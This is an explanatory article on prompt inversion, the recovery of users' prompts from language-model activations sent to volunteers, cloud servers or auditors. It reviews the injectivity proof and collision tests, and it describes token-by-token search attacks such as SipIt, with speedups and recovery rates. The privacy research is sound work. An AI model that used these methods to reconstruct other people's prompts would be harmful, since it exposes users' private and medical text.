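# Recovering prompts from language-model activations, and the risk of pooling them across users

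## What are activations, and who gets to see them?

An activation is the list of numbers that a language model computes for one position in a text at one of its layers. A model computes thousands of these lists while answering a prompt. They mean nothing to a human reader, but anyone who holds them can often work out the prompt, sometimes word for word. Researchers call this prompt inversion. It is therefore mostly a mistake to treat activations as safe to send where the prompt itself would never be sent, such as to a cloud company or a stranger's computer, though engineers have often done so.

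In *What Does the Server See?*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) took the role of a cloud server that receives activations from a user's device. Across ten models, they recovered on average between 92 and 99.9 percent of the tokens (words and pieces of words) in general questions and in patients' messages to doctors. Like the other published attacks, this was a laboratory demonstration. It used models with open weights, which anyone can download and run.

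### One prompt on its way through a model

*Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* (Luo, Yu and Xiao, 2025) follows the phrase "It is in the spirit" through GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. A tokenizer first cuts the phrase into tokens and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary of 50,257 entries. Each word in this phrase is one token, so the phrase becomes 1026, 318, 287, 262, 4437. The tokenizer splits rarer words into several tokens.

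Next, the model fetches five rows from its embedding table, which has one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. In the version of GPT-2 that Luo and colleagues used, each row holds 1,280 numbers. Anyone with the table can recover the tokens from these rows, since the same token always gives the same row.

The five rows then pass through the model's 36 layers, each of which takes in five lists and puts out five new ones of the same length. In each layer, a step called attention mixes information between positions, and another step transforms each position separately. Each output list is an activation, so this phrase produces 180 activations, or 230,400 numbers. To predict the next token, the model directly uses only the last layer's activation at "spirit", which a final step converts into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The model picks a token from those scores, appends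 it to the text and repeats the process.

In models that generate text, the activation at position t depends only on tokens 1 to t, a property called causal attention. The activation at "in" would therefore be the same if the phrase continued "in the kitchen". Luo and colleagues compare "Look at the dog sitting on the floor" with the same sentence about a cat. The activations at the first three positions are identical because the words up to that point are the same. The activations differ sharply at the fourth position and much less at later ones.

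With causal attention, a token's activations don't depend on later tokens, so a model that adds a word doesn't have to recompute anything for the words before it. This also makes it much easier for an attacker to reconstruct a prompt, because they can work out the first token without knowing the second, then use the first to work out the second, and so on, rather than guess the whole text at once. In models such as Google's BERT, attention runs in both directions, so a token's activations depend on later tokens too.

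A single activation can be large enough to hold a long prompt. In Llama-3-8B, a mid-sized open model from Meta, each activation consists of 4,096 numbers, according to *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Dong, Meng and colleagues, 2025). At 16 bits per number, that is 65,536 bits. The model's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so identifying one token takes about 17 bits. If the model packed the text perfectly, one activation could therefore hold a prompt of about 3,800 tokens.

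*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proved that, under standard conditions, the layers almost surely turn different prompts into different lists of numbers. Spare room alone does not prove that the information is there, because the layers could in principle merge different prompts into the same list.

### Where activations leave the owner's hands

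When a whole model runs on one machine, its activations usually disappear when the computation ends. The risk begins when someone else receives or keeps them. Some arrangements where this happens are in use in 2026, while others are prototypes or scenarios in research papers.

The best-known case is Petals, a system from Hugging Face and Yandex Research that spreads a model's layers over many volunteers' computers, because large models do not fit on an ordinary graphics card. The user's machine turns the prompt into embeddings and sends activations to a stranger's computer, which runs the next block of layers and sends new activations to the next stranger's computer, and so on. Qu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models* that six participants with 24-gigabyte cards are enough to serve Llama-65B. They also name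 the open-source project LocalAI and the startup Nesa as adopters of the same idea.

Petals looks dormant. SourcePulse's *petals by bigscience-workshop*, a tracker page for the code, lists the last change as two years ago, and Yandex Research's *Petals* says the service works only while enough volunteers share their GPUs. Petals is better evidence of how such a network works than of how much traffic one carries today.

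The same network also allows split fine-tuning, which is further training of a model whose layers sit on several machines. In Yandex Research's example, the user runs an ordinary training loop while volunteers' computers do most of the calculation. The activations of the training texts then travel the same route as those of a prompt. A hospital or law firm could therefore send volunteers' computers the activations of a whole archive of documents rather than those of a single question.

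Splits between a device and a cloud have a more commercial motive. Fan and colleagues describe the usual form, in which a phone or laptop runs the first few layers and sends the resulting activations to a server, which runs the rest and picks the next token. The split point is the layer after which the device hands over to the server. Because the server produces the answer, only the prompt can be kept private from it. *RAC* (2026), a paper on compressing activations in transit, describes a variant in which the device runs both the first and the last layers, so the cloud receives neither the prompt nor the answer as text. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) presents a prototype of that variant. For Mistral 7B, which has 32 layers, the prototype keeps two layers at each end on the user's machine and runs the middle 28 on a rented cloud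 processor.

Protopia AI sells a related product, *Stained Glass Transform for Nemotron-3-Super-120B*, on Amazon's cloud marketplace. The program sits in front of a model, turns the user's messages into altered embeddings and sends those to the server. The current version dates from 9 September 2026, and a year's licence for one running copy costs $250,000. Because the program changes the numbers first, the customer does not send raw activations, meaning activations stored or sent exactly as the model computed them. The listing has no customer reviews and does not show how many firms use the product.

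Outside auditors, unlike other recipients, would receive activations for safety purposes. Dong and colleagues cite research in which activations reveal factual errors, jailbreaks (prompts that bypass a model's restrictions) and hidden backdoors. A company might therefore give an auditor its model's activations but withhold its customers' prompts, believing that this protects the customers. The auditor in their paper is hypothetical. The actual system behind the scenario is research code, such as Microsoft's TaskTracker, which they link to.

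Storing data derived from activations can expose it even if nobody hands it over. While a model generates an answer, it keeps a KV cache, a set of numbers derived from the activations of earlier tokens. The Mistral prototype stores one on the cloud machine for each session. Nikolaou and colleagues list a leaked KV cache as one way an attacker could obtain a model's internal states.

Some research services are designed to let people look at activations. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) hosts large open models at a US supercomputing centre and gives researchers free remote access to every step of the computation. NDIF's *The Fabric* invites researchers with a US affiliation or collaboration to open accounts, and its *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists models as large as Llama-3.1-405B. Users submit their own prompts, so they learn nothing new about them by recording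 the activations. The risk arises afterwards, if a researcher shares the recordings or publishes them as a dataset. This would hardly matter if the prompts were Wikipedia texts, but if they were patient records, it could amount to publishing the records.

Many people's activations may also end up in one collection, or pooled store, at any of these points.

### Who the attacker is

Most of the attack papers assume an honest-but-curious party, a participant that follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the data it receives. Qu and colleagues take the idea from secure multi-party computation, the branch of cryptography in which several parties compute a result together without showing each other their inputs. Their attacker is a volunteer who runs the assigned layers correctly, passes on the results and keeps a copy. The volunteer can reconstruct the prompt weeks later on another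 machine. The user still receives a correct answer on time, so there is no misbehaviour to detect.

An attacker's knowledge of the model matters as much as the activations it receives. A white-box attacker knows all the weights that produced the activations and can run guesses of the prompt through the same layers. Attackers normally have this access when the model is open, which designers sometimes overlook. For example, the Mistral prototype keeps the embedding table on the user's machine, on the grounds that the cloud server needs it to match activations to tokens. But Mistral 7B has open weights, so a curious operator can download the table.

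A grey-box attacker knows some of the weights. Typically, the model is a public one that a user has adapted with LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. In the setting of Qu and colleagues, each volunteer knows the public model and the extra weights for its own layers, but not those for other layers.

A black-box attacker does not know the weights that produced the activations, but it can usually still experiment with the model. Luo and colleagues' attacker joins the network as an ordinary user, submits its own prompts, and records the activations that come back to a server it also runs. Dong and colleagues let their auditor query the model in a similar way. Both can collect pairs of known text and matching activations, then use them to train a second model that translates activations back into text.

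### How to read a recovery rate

Two measures are common in this literature, and they can differ widely for the same attack. Token recovery is the share of a prompt's tokens that the attack gets right. Exact recovery is the share of prompts that it gets entirely right. An attack that gets nine out of ten tokens right in every prompt has a token recovery of 90 percent and an exact recovery of zero.

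The gap grows as prompts get longer. If an attack got each token right 99 percent of the time, with independent errors, it would reproduce a 100-token prompt perfectly only about 37 percent of the time (0.99^100).

Errors clustered in some prompts in an experiment on a small version of GPT-2. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) attacked 450 prompts of ten tokens each. They got 542 of the 4,500 tokens wrong, a token recovery of about 88 percent, and 66.9 percent of the prompts came back exactly. If the same number of errors had been spread at random, only about 28 percent would have. The errors cluster because the method works from left to right, and one wrong token disrupts the reconstruction of everything after it. With the settings that used the least compute, exact recovery fell to 35 percent on web text and 10 percent on Wikipedia sentences.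 With those that used the most, it rose to 97.5 percent on web text. Even when only 10 percent of the Wikipedia sentences were recovered exactly, the reconstructions scored 0.71 on average for similarity to the original, where 1 is a perfect copy.

Percentages from different papers are not always comparable. Qu and colleagues count a token only if it is in the right position, while Dong and colleagues' matching score is based on the token overlap between the original and recovered texts.

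An average also doesn't show which tokens were missed, which may matter most for privacy. In Słowikowski and Majewski's experiment, the missed tokens were mostly commas and words like "the" and "and", while names, technical terms and digits were nearly always recovered. A prompt could therefore count as a failure under exact recovery even if everything sensitive in it was recovered. Qu and colleagues found something closer to the opposite. With the attacker 60 layers deep in Llama-65B, they recovered 88.4 percent of tokens but only 66 percent of names and other key terms in full, because a name often spans several tokens and all of them must be correct. In one airline review, the flight number JP650 came back as "pp250", while the passenger's remarks about the crew, the pillow and the blanket came back verbatim.

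## Why does an activation identify the prompt behind it?

Recovery rates like these contradict the old intuition that a neural network's deep layers keep the gist of a text and throw away its wording. The intuition has some mathematical support, because many steps inside a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all language models, can give the same output for different inputs. Layer normalisation, for example, subtracts the average from a list of numbers and divides the result by its spread, so it turns (1, 2, 3) and (10, 20, 30) into practically the same list. Attention takes weighted averages, and different lists can have the same average. Each layer also adds its result to its input, and the two can cancel. Nikolaou and colleagues also cite a result showing that in stacks made only of attention layers, the activations at different positions become nearly alike very quickly with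 depth.

Many prompts that end in "answer yes or no" get the same answer, but their activations can still differ, because two very different activations can both give "yes" the highest score. According to a blog walk-through of Nikolaou and colleagues' paper, thousands of people posted ChatGPT screenshots that supposedly disproved it. But those screenshots show only answers, and the paper's claim is about activations.

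The many-to-one steps are also weaker evidence than they look. They merge certain lists of numbers, but the only lists that reach them come from prompts, and the number of possible prompts, though enormous, is finite. Merging lists like (1, 2, 3) and (10, 20, 30) only matters if two prompts produce such a pair at the same point in the network, which would be an unlikely coincidence when each list has thousands of numbers.

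### The theorem

In October 2025, Nikolaou and colleagues posted a proof that two different prompts almost never produce the same activation. They published it in 2026 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Their theorem concerns decoder-only transformers, the text-generating models with causal attention. In a model with weights θ, r(s; θ) is the last layer's activation at the last token of a prompt s. If someone draws the starting weights at random and trains the model for any finite number of steps, then with probability one, r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ) for every two different prompts s and s′. This means the function from prompts to these activations is injective.

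"With probability one" allows exceptions. A dart thrown at a board can land exactly on a line with no thickness, but the probability is zero because the line has no area. Likewise, the set of weights at which two prompts produce the same activation has "measure zero" among all possible weights.

The theorem is about the last token's activation because it is the only one in a layer that depends on the whole prompt. The result also applies to the full set of activations, one per position, from an earlier layer. Later layers compute the last token's activation from that set, so two prompts with identical sets would also have identical last-token activations. An earlier proof by Sutter and colleagues (2025) covered only the full set, and only before training.

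### How the proof works

The proof holds the prompts fixed and treats the weights as the variable. It first shows that every activation is a real-analytic function of the weights, meaning that near any point it equals a convergent power series. Polynomials and exponentials are analytic, and so are their sums, products, compositions and quotients, as long as no denominator is zero. A transformer is built from these functions. Attention divides by a sum of exponentials, which is always positive. Layer normalisation divides by a square root, and a small constant ε under the root keeps it above zero.

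Analytic functions are very rigid. If one of them is zero throughout some region, however small, it is zero everywhere. The sine function, for instance, is zero only at isolated points. By contrast, the function max(0, x), which engineers call ReLU and use in some networks, is zero for every negative x without being zero everywhere, so it is not analytic. Now take two different prompts and let

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

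be the squared distance between their last activations. Since h is analytic, there are only two possibilities: either the prompts collide at every setting of the weights, or the settings at which they collide have measure zero.

One choice of weights that gives the two prompts different last activations is enough to rule out the first possibility, and Nikolaou and colleagues construct one by hand. For prompts that end in different tokens, they set the weights of all layers to zero, so that each layer passes its input on unchanged, and give the two tokens different embeddings. For prompts of different lengths, they zero the layers again and give the two last positions different position embeddings. For prompts that have the same length and last token but differ earlier, they set up one attention head (one of the parallel attention units in a layer) so that the last position draws almost entirely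 on the first position where the prompts differ. The head copies information about the token there into the last activation, which then differs between the prompts.

So two different prompts give the same activation only for a set of weights of measure zero. Because there are finitely many pairs of prompts, the union of these sets also has measure zero. If the starting weights are drawn at random from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian, then with probability one no two prompts give the same activation at initialization.

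Training could still undo this if it moved a whole region of weights onto the thin set where prompts collide. One step of gradient descent replaces θ by θ − η∇L(θ), where L measures the model's error on some text and η is the step size. The step can flatten a region only where its determinant, which measures how it scales small volumes, is zero. The determinant is an analytic function of the weights, so again a single nonzero value shows that it is zero only on a thin set. When all weights are zero, it equals (1 − η²‖w‖²)^d, where d is the length of an activation and w is the gap between a uniform guess and the correct next token. Since ‖w‖ is always below 1, this value is positive for any step size between 0 and 1. The random weights therefore stay spread out after every step, whichever texts are used for training.

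The activations of two different prompts may well move closer together during training, but they have no chance of becoming exactly equal.

### Where real models depart from the assumptions

Some of the theorem's assumptions hold for every real model, such as a finite vocabulary, a maximum prompt length, at least one attention head per layer and activations of more than four numbers. The theorem also assumes smooth activation functions, which most recent models use instead of ReLU. It doesn't cover models with ReLU, so it leaves open whether their prompts collide.

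The assumption about positions is more of a problem, because the theorem does not automatically carry over to every architecture. The proof uses GPT-2's design, in which the model learns a separate list of numbers for each position and adds it to the token's embedding. Llama and Mistral instead use rotary positions, which affect only how much weight attention gives to each earlier token. Without a start-of-text marker, such a model would produce exactly the same last activation for the prompts "the" and "the the", whatever its learned weights. Every position starts from the same list, and a weighted average of identical lists is that list again, so the positions stay identical through every layer. Llama and Mistral avoid this because their tokenizers normally put a start-of-text marker before the prompt, so the lists are no longer all the same. The example is contrived, and anyone holding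 the activations at every position could tell the two prompts apart by counting them.

*Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends the result to each layer separately. At a given layer, either some pair of prompts collides at every setting of the weights, as in this example, or almost no setting produces a collision. The paper also extends the part about training from plain gradient descent to smooth optimisers such as Adam, which are closer to what companies use. Its argument doesn't cover training that clips weights or gradients (cuts them off at a maximum size) or updates the weights in low precision. Both are standard for large models, so the guarantee strictly covers few of the models in use. A smaller gap is that common code sets some starting weights to exactly zero or one, so their distribution has no density over all the weights.

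A designer can also create collisions on purpose by giving two tokens exactly the same embedding. Swapping one token for the other then changes nothing in any layer, as Nikolaou and colleagues point out.

### Searching for collisions

Real models do not quite meet the assumptions, so they need to be tested for collisions. Nikolaou and colleagues sampled 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, two large collections of mostly web text and a set of Python programs. They compared the last-token activations of every pair, about 5 billion pairs per model, and counted a distance below 0.000001 as a collision. They found no collisions in any model or layer. The table gives the distance between the closest pair.

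| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Phi-4 (14B, weights rounded to 4 bits) | 0.010 | 1.025 | 8.759 |
| Llama-3.1-70B (weights rounded to 4 bits) | 0.005 | 0.465 | 3.975 |

Even the smallest distance, 0.001 in the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, is a thousand times the threshold. The distances also grow with depth, whereas we would expect them to shrink if deep layers discarded the wording. But the activations also get larger from layer to layer, so this growth doesn't show that deep layers separate prompts better. When von Strauss divided the distances by the average size of the activations, the results stayed roughly constant with depth.

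A random sample may miss the closest pairs, so Nikolaou and colleagues also ran a more targeted search on GPT-2 Small and Gemma3-1B. They took the ten prompts whose activations lay closest together, extended each with every token in the vocabulary, and compared the results. They found no collisions in either model and report comparing more than 343 billion pairs per model. That figure fits Gemma, whose vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens gives 34 billion pairs for each of the ten prompts, but GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would give only about 13 billion pairs in total.

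The blog walk-through calls these searches a sanity check with a somewhat arbitrary threshold, which seems fair. GPT-2 has about 127 trillion possible three-token prompts, so any search can cover only a tiny fraction of possible prompts. The hardest case for a last-token activation is probably two long prompts that differ in a single early word. The searches barely test this case, because random samples rarely contain such a pair and the targeted search changed only the final token.

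Von Strauss tried to measure how far an activation moves per changed token by comparing random pairs of prompts. Among the least sensitive 1 percent of pairs, this figure tended to fall as prompts grew from 16 to 512 tokens, and he concludes that models pack long prompts somewhat more tightly. But two unrelated prompts differ at nearly every position, so dividing by the number of differing tokens almost automatically makes the figure smaller for long prompts. These measurements therefore leave it unclear how well one activation preserves a single early word in a long document.

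### What rounding does to the argument

The theorem assumes exact real numbers, but computers round. A weight stored in 16 bits can take at most 65,536 values, so a model has finitely many possible weight settings. Any finite set has measure zero, so proving that the exceptions have measure zero doesn't rule out exceptions among these settings. The theorem also guarantees only that two activations differ, not by how much. A difference of 10⁻³⁰ would satisfy it, but rounding would erase that difference. The measured distances between activations are therefore better evidence than the theorem for models run on actual computers.

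Von Strauss proves that the activations in a set stay distinct if the error in each is less than half the smallest distance between any two of them. If the closest pair is 0.620 apart, as in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, errors smaller than 0.310 cannot make any two activations identical. Errors of 0.310 or more could, by moving both members of the closest pair to their midpoint.

The same reasoning gives a safe limit for rounding. Rounding each of the d numbers in an activation to the nearest multiple of δ moves the activation by at most √d · δ/2. Collisions are therefore impossible if δ is below m/√d, where m is the smallest distance between the activations of two different prompts. Llama-3.1-8B has d = 4,096, so √d is 64, and the limit for the sampled prompts is about 0.0097 in the last layer and 0.000016 in the first. These limits cover the worst case, and coarser rounding often causes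 no collisions, because the rounding errors would have to cancel the difference between two activations in every coordinate.

Von Strauss ran Llama-3 and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters in 16-bit arithmetic, on prompts from a pool of 100,000 film reviews and web texts. No two prompts had bit-for-bit identical activations at any layer, even after he rounded the activations to 8 bits. At 4 bits, which leave 16 possible values for each number, 1,713 pairs of prompts had identical activations in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mostly in the deeper layers. He deliberately used a crude rounding method that set one scale for a whole layer according to its largest number, so a few extreme values could use up most of the 16 levels.

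Rounding a model's weights, unlike rounding its activations, produces a slightly different model, whose activations the computer can still calculate in higher precision. Nikolaou and colleagues tested rounded weights too and found no collisions. Their figures only partly support their claim that rounding the weights "more than doubles" the smallest distance. With 8-bit weights, the smallest distance in the last layer more than doubles in all three models they compare, but with 4-bit weights it grows by a factor of 2.1 in Phi-4-mini, 1.8 in Llama-3.1-8B and 1.5 in Mistral-7B.

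The starting figure for Llama is also uncertain. The comparison lists 1.274 for unrounded Llama, but the main test lists 0.620 for Llama and 1.274 for Mistral, so one of the numbers may be a copying error. Either way, a larger raw distance does not show that rounding makes prompts easier to tell apart, because rounding may have made the activations larger overall.

### Distinct does not mean easy to recover

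A unique activation identifies its prompt only if there is a practical way to search for that prompt. Cryptographic hash functions give different outputs for practically all inputs, yet their designers made it infeasible to work back from the output to the input. The theorem alone does not rule out that transformers are just as hard to invert.

*On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) proves that many building blocks of modern networks are almost always surjective, meaning that every possible output can be produced by some input. This does not contradict the theorem, because the inputs in that result are arbitrary lists of numbers rather than prompts. A finite number of prompts can produce only a finite number of activations, so almost no list of 4,096 numbers is the activation of a prompt. An attacker who searches arbitrary input lists may therefore find one that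 closely reproduces an activation but does not correspond to any text.

An attacker who has only the last activation cannot feasibly try every prompt, because GPT-2 has about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of 20 tokens. The theorem implies that, in exact arithmetic, only one of them produces that activation, but it doesn't provide a quick way to find it. Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient exact method for this case to future work. Their algorithm, SipIt, requires the activations at every position, which let it test one token at a time. A 20-token prompt then takes at most 20 × 50,257 attempts, or about a million.

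## How can a prompt be recovered exactly, one token at a time?

An attacker who holds the activation at every position and can run the same model can recover the prompt one token at a time. With causal attention, the first activation depends only on the first token, so the attacker can run every token in the vocabulary as a one-token prompt and keep the one whose activation matches. They then append every possible second token to it, run these two-token prompts, and keep the one that matches the second activation. They repeat this until the end of the prompt.

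Recovering a prompt of N tokens one token at a time takes at most V × N trials, where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, whereas guessing whole prompts could take V^N. For a 50-token prompt and Llama-3.1-8B's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, the maximum is about 6.4 million trials, compared with about 10²⁵⁵ possible prompts.

### A toy model

Suppose a model has one layer and a vocabulary of three tokens, with the codes a = 1, b = 2 and c = 4. Each activation is a single number, equal to the token's code plus half the previous activation. The halved number stands in for attention because it carries forward information about earlier tokens. The prompt "b, c, a" gives the activations 2, 4 + 1 = 5, and 1 + 2.5 = 3.5.

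An attacker who knows the rule and holds the numbers 2, 5 and 3.5 can compute what each token would have given at each position:

| Position | Activation held | If a | If b | If c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | **2** | 4 |
| 2, after b | 5 | 2 | 3 | **5** |
| 3, after b, c | 3.5 | **3.5** | 4.5 | 6.5 |

The table has nine entries, so the attacker needs at most nine trials, although there are 27 possible prompts. If they try the tokens in alphabetical order and stop at each match, they need only six.

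In this toy example, the attacker could also subtract half the previous activation and read off the code. Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for a real model with dozens of layers, but the search works without one because it only runs the model forwards.

The search also tolerates small errors. The candidates in each row of the table are at least 1 apart, so the right one is still the nearest if the error is below 0.5. If the attacker receives 2.3, 4.8 and 3.9, for example, the nearest candidates are still b, c and a. Errors don't add up from one position to the next, because once the attacker has settled on b, they compute the next row from its exact value, 2, rather than the 2.3 they received. But if the last number arrived as 4.1, an error of 0.6, it would be closer to 4.5 than to 3.5, and the attacker would choose b instead of a.

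Nikolaou and colleagues prove the general version of this half-gap rule for their algorithm, SipIt. Given the tokens already recovered, each token in the vocabulary would produce some activation at the next position. Let Δ be the smallest distance between any two of these activations. If the error in the attacker's activation is below Δ/2 at every position, SipIt recovers the whole prompt in at most V × N trials. The right candidate is then less than Δ/2 from the attacker's activation, and every other candidate is more than Δ/2 away because it is at least Δ from the right one.

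The gap Δ differs for every prompt and position. The rule is less strict than von Strauss's condition for keeping a whole set of activations distinct, because it compares only prompts that are identical up to the last token. Two unrelated prompts could have very similar activations without causing errors in the search, since the attacker already knows how the text begins.

### Making the search work on real models

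Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025) ran this search on the open models Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B in *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs*. They had to solve two practical problems.

The first is that the same model can give slightly different activations for the same prompt. Computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1. Graphics processors split long sums among many threads, which may finish in a different order each time, and results also vary between different hardware. An attacker who insisted on an exact match might therefore reject the right token.

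Thomas and colleagues accept a candidate if its activation is within a set tolerance of the one they hold. They measure the distance between the two activations by adding up the absolute differences between their numbers. If no candidate is within the tolerance, they take the closest one. They chose the tolerance for each layer by testing the attack on 50 other prompts. A real attacker could do the same, since anyone can run the model on known text.

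The other problem is time. An attacker who tried Llama's tokens in random order would test about 64,000 of them, on average, at every position before finding the right one. But most text is fairly predictable, so Thomas and colleagues used the model under attack to rank the possible next tokens by how likely they were to follow the text recovered so far, and tried the most likely first. This reduced the average to about 100 tries per token. They also saved intermediate results for the recovered text instead of recomputing them for every candidate. Together, these changes cut the time for a 50-token prompt from many hours to about two minutes.

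They tested the attack on 1,000 educational web texts, each cut to at most 50 tokens. The texts were newer than the models' training data, so the ranking model could not have memorised them. In Gemma, the attack recovered every prompt exactly at all six layers they tested, from layer 1 to layer 26. In Llama, it recovered every prompt exactly up to layer 16, 99.9 percent at layer 21 and 99.7 percent at layer 26. In smaller tests, it exactly recovered nearly all prompts longer than 200 tokens.

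The few failures came mainly from the shortcut. The ranking model sometimes put a plausible but wrong token near the top of the list, and the attack accepted it because it fell within the tolerance. The right token was usually closer, but the attack stopped before reaching it. This happened mostly around line breaks and hyphens, and sometimes where a writer had accidentally repeated a word, as in "the price price was high". Grammatical repetitions, like "had had", caused no trouble. Checking the whole vocabulary before choosing would avoid these mistakes but take far longer. As a compromise, an attacker could run the full search only on prompts whose reconstruction looks wrong.

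The later conference version, *Hidden No More* (2025), calls the attack conceptually simple but says that, as far as its authors know, nobody had previously described it or shown that it works in practice. Thomas and colleagues developed it mainly to break schemes that shuffle the activations, and treated the search on unshuffled activations as a warm-up.

### SipIt

SipIt works in the same way but orders its guesses using a gradient instead of how likely each token is to come next. It calculates how a small change to the guessed token's embedding would change the activation, and uses this gradient to choose tokens that should bring the activation closer to the one the attacker holds. It still checks each candidate by running it through the model.

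Nikolaou and colleagues tested SipIt on GPT-2 Small with 100 prompts of 20 tokens each. Ninety were meaningful sentences and ten were random sequences of tokens. SipIt recovered all 100 exactly, in 28 seconds on average on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor. The same search with randomly ordered guesses also recovered every prompt but took 3,890 seconds (about 65 minutes). SipIt's times had a standard deviation of 36 seconds, so some prompts must have taken much longer than average.

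They also tried HardPrompts, an older method that uses gradients to find a prompt with roughly the desired effect. It took 6,133 seconds on average and recovered none of the prompts. The random search is the more useful comparison, because HardPrompts wasn't designed to find the exact original.

The random sequences are a small part of this test, but they matter because a language model predicts ordinary sentences well and passwords or serial numbers poorly. SipIt's gradient does not depend on the text being plausible, so SipIt should handle such strings better. Thomas and colleagues' attack could still find them, but it would have to try more tokens from its list at each position, and each extra guess is another chance to accept a wrong token.

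An attacker who receives activations from a deep layer has to run each candidate through more layers. But in further tests with prompts of 20 to 200 tokens, SipIt's running time rose only slightly from the first layer to the last. Nikolaou and colleagues suggest that the search needs fewer guesses in deep layers, which would offset the extra work per guess.

Thomas and colleagues' algorithm needs only about 100 tries because it stops at the first candidate within the tolerance. This makes the SipIt paper's comparison less convincing, since it says the earlier attack has to score every token in the vocabulary before choosing one. The methods actually differ in that SipIt is proven to find the right prompt under the theorem's assumptions, while the earlier attack relies on the observation that collisions don't seem to occur.

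Nikolaou and colleagues also ran SipIt on versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with weights rounded to 4 bits. They used 50 prompts of ten tokens each and again recovered every token.

| Model | Vocabulary | Average time per prompt | Average share of vocabulary tried per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 32,000 | 112 seconds | 0.19% (about 61 tokens) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 128,255 | 549 seconds | 0.21% (about 269 tokens) |

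SipIt had to try nearly the same share of the vocabulary in both models, so the number of guesses grew roughly in proportion to vocabulary size. This is consistent with the V × N formula, though two models are too few to test it well.

SipIt took 55 seconds per token on Llama, while Thomas and colleagues' attack took about 2.4 seconds. The two groups may have used different hardware, but ranking tokens with a language model also meant that Thomas and colleagues' attack needed fewer guesses, and SipIt has to calculate gradients as well. Thomas and colleagues' attack therefore looks more practical for ordinary text, although it lacks a proof.

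The runs on rounded models show that SipIt works on compressed models, which many people use because they fit on cheaper hardware. Nikolaou and colleagues also present these runs as evidence that SipIt tolerates noise, which is doubtful because they rounded the weights and not the activations. An attacker with the same rounded weights gets the same activations as the victim, apart from tiny differences in arithmetic, so there is hardly any noise. A test of the half-gap rule would have to disturb the activations themselves, or run the attack with weights that differ from the victim's.

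### Why an independent test recovered less

An independent test in October 2026 fell well short of Nikolaou and colleagues' perfect results. Politis and Pappas (2026) report running SipIt on Mistral-7B-Instruct in *LLM-Attack Suite*, a framework for comparing privacy attacks. Using activations from depths 1, 4 and 8, they recovered between 77.0 and 84.5 percent of the tokens, depending on the depth and the arithmetic.

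Rounding in the computation does not explain the gap. Politis and Pappas ran every test in both 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic, and the results differed by at most 1.41 percentage points. Collisions are also unlikely to explain it, since Nikolaou and colleagues found none in Mistral and recovered all their prompts from its rounded version.

The most likely cause is that Politis and Pappas stopped the search early. Their own version of SipIt allows a fixed number of steps for each token. When the steps run out, it returns the best token it has tried, even if that token does not match. They note that exact recovery is then no longer guaranteed, because the proof assumes the search can go through the entire vocabulary.

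Their companion paper, *What Gradients Add to Text Leakage in Split Language Models* (2026), shows how much this limit matters. Politis and Pappas fine-tuned GPT-2 and ran SipIt on 256 Wikipedia passages of 32 tokens each, with limits of 32, 64 and 128 steps. In each run, the attacker had either the exact weights of the fine-tuned layers or only the public weights from before the fine-tuning. The table gives the percentage of tokens recovered.

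| Steps per token | Layer 3, exact weights | Layer 3, public weights | Layer 6, exact weights | Layer 6, public weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 95.2 | 93.9 | 93.8 | 91.5 |
| 64 | 97.9 | 96.5 | 96.1 | 93.8 |
| 128 | 98.9 | 97.4 | 98.1 | 95.2 |

Every increase in the number of steps improved the result. With exact weights, going from 32 to 128 steps removed more than two thirds of the errors. This is hard to explain unless the activations contained the missing tokens and the search had not reached them. If each step tests one token, even 128 steps cover only about 0.25 percent of GPT-2's vocabulary. Słowikowski and Majewski's results on GPT-2 support this explanation, since their exact recovery also rose steeply with compute.

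With the public weights, the same increase in steps removed only about half of the errors. The attacker calculates each candidate's activation with slightly wrong weights, so even the right token does not quite match the observed activation. If a wrong token matches more closely, more searching will not help. With public weights at layer 3 and 128 steps, SipIt recovered 97.4 percent of the tokens but only 43.8 percent of the passages exactly, because a single wrong token spoils an exact copy.

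It is less certain how much of the Mistral result this explains. Politis and Pappas list no step limit for those runs and describe the target only as undefended, so the attacker's weights may not have matched the target's. But a limit like those in the GPT-2 tests could easily have caused errors. Nikolaou and colleagues' version of SipIt averaged about 61 guesses per token on the rounded Mistral, so a limit of 32 steps would often be too low, and even 128 might be too low for the hardest tokens. The sample was also small, with ten documents for each combination of depth and arithmetic.

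A real attacker would not have to accept such a limit. If they have the right weights and no candidate comes within the tolerance, they know they haven't found the token yet, and they can search for as long as they like because the stored activations don't change. The 77 to 85 percent for Mistral is therefore better read as the result of a short search than as the most an attacker could recover.

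### What the search needs

The attacker needs the model's weights only up to the layer that produced the activations. For example, a server that receives activations after layer 2 needs the embedding table and the first two layers. Keeping only the later layers secret therefore does nothing to stop this attack. Fine-tuning the early layers of an open model means the public weights no longer match exactly, but in the GPT-2 test this reduced token recovery by only one to three percentage points.

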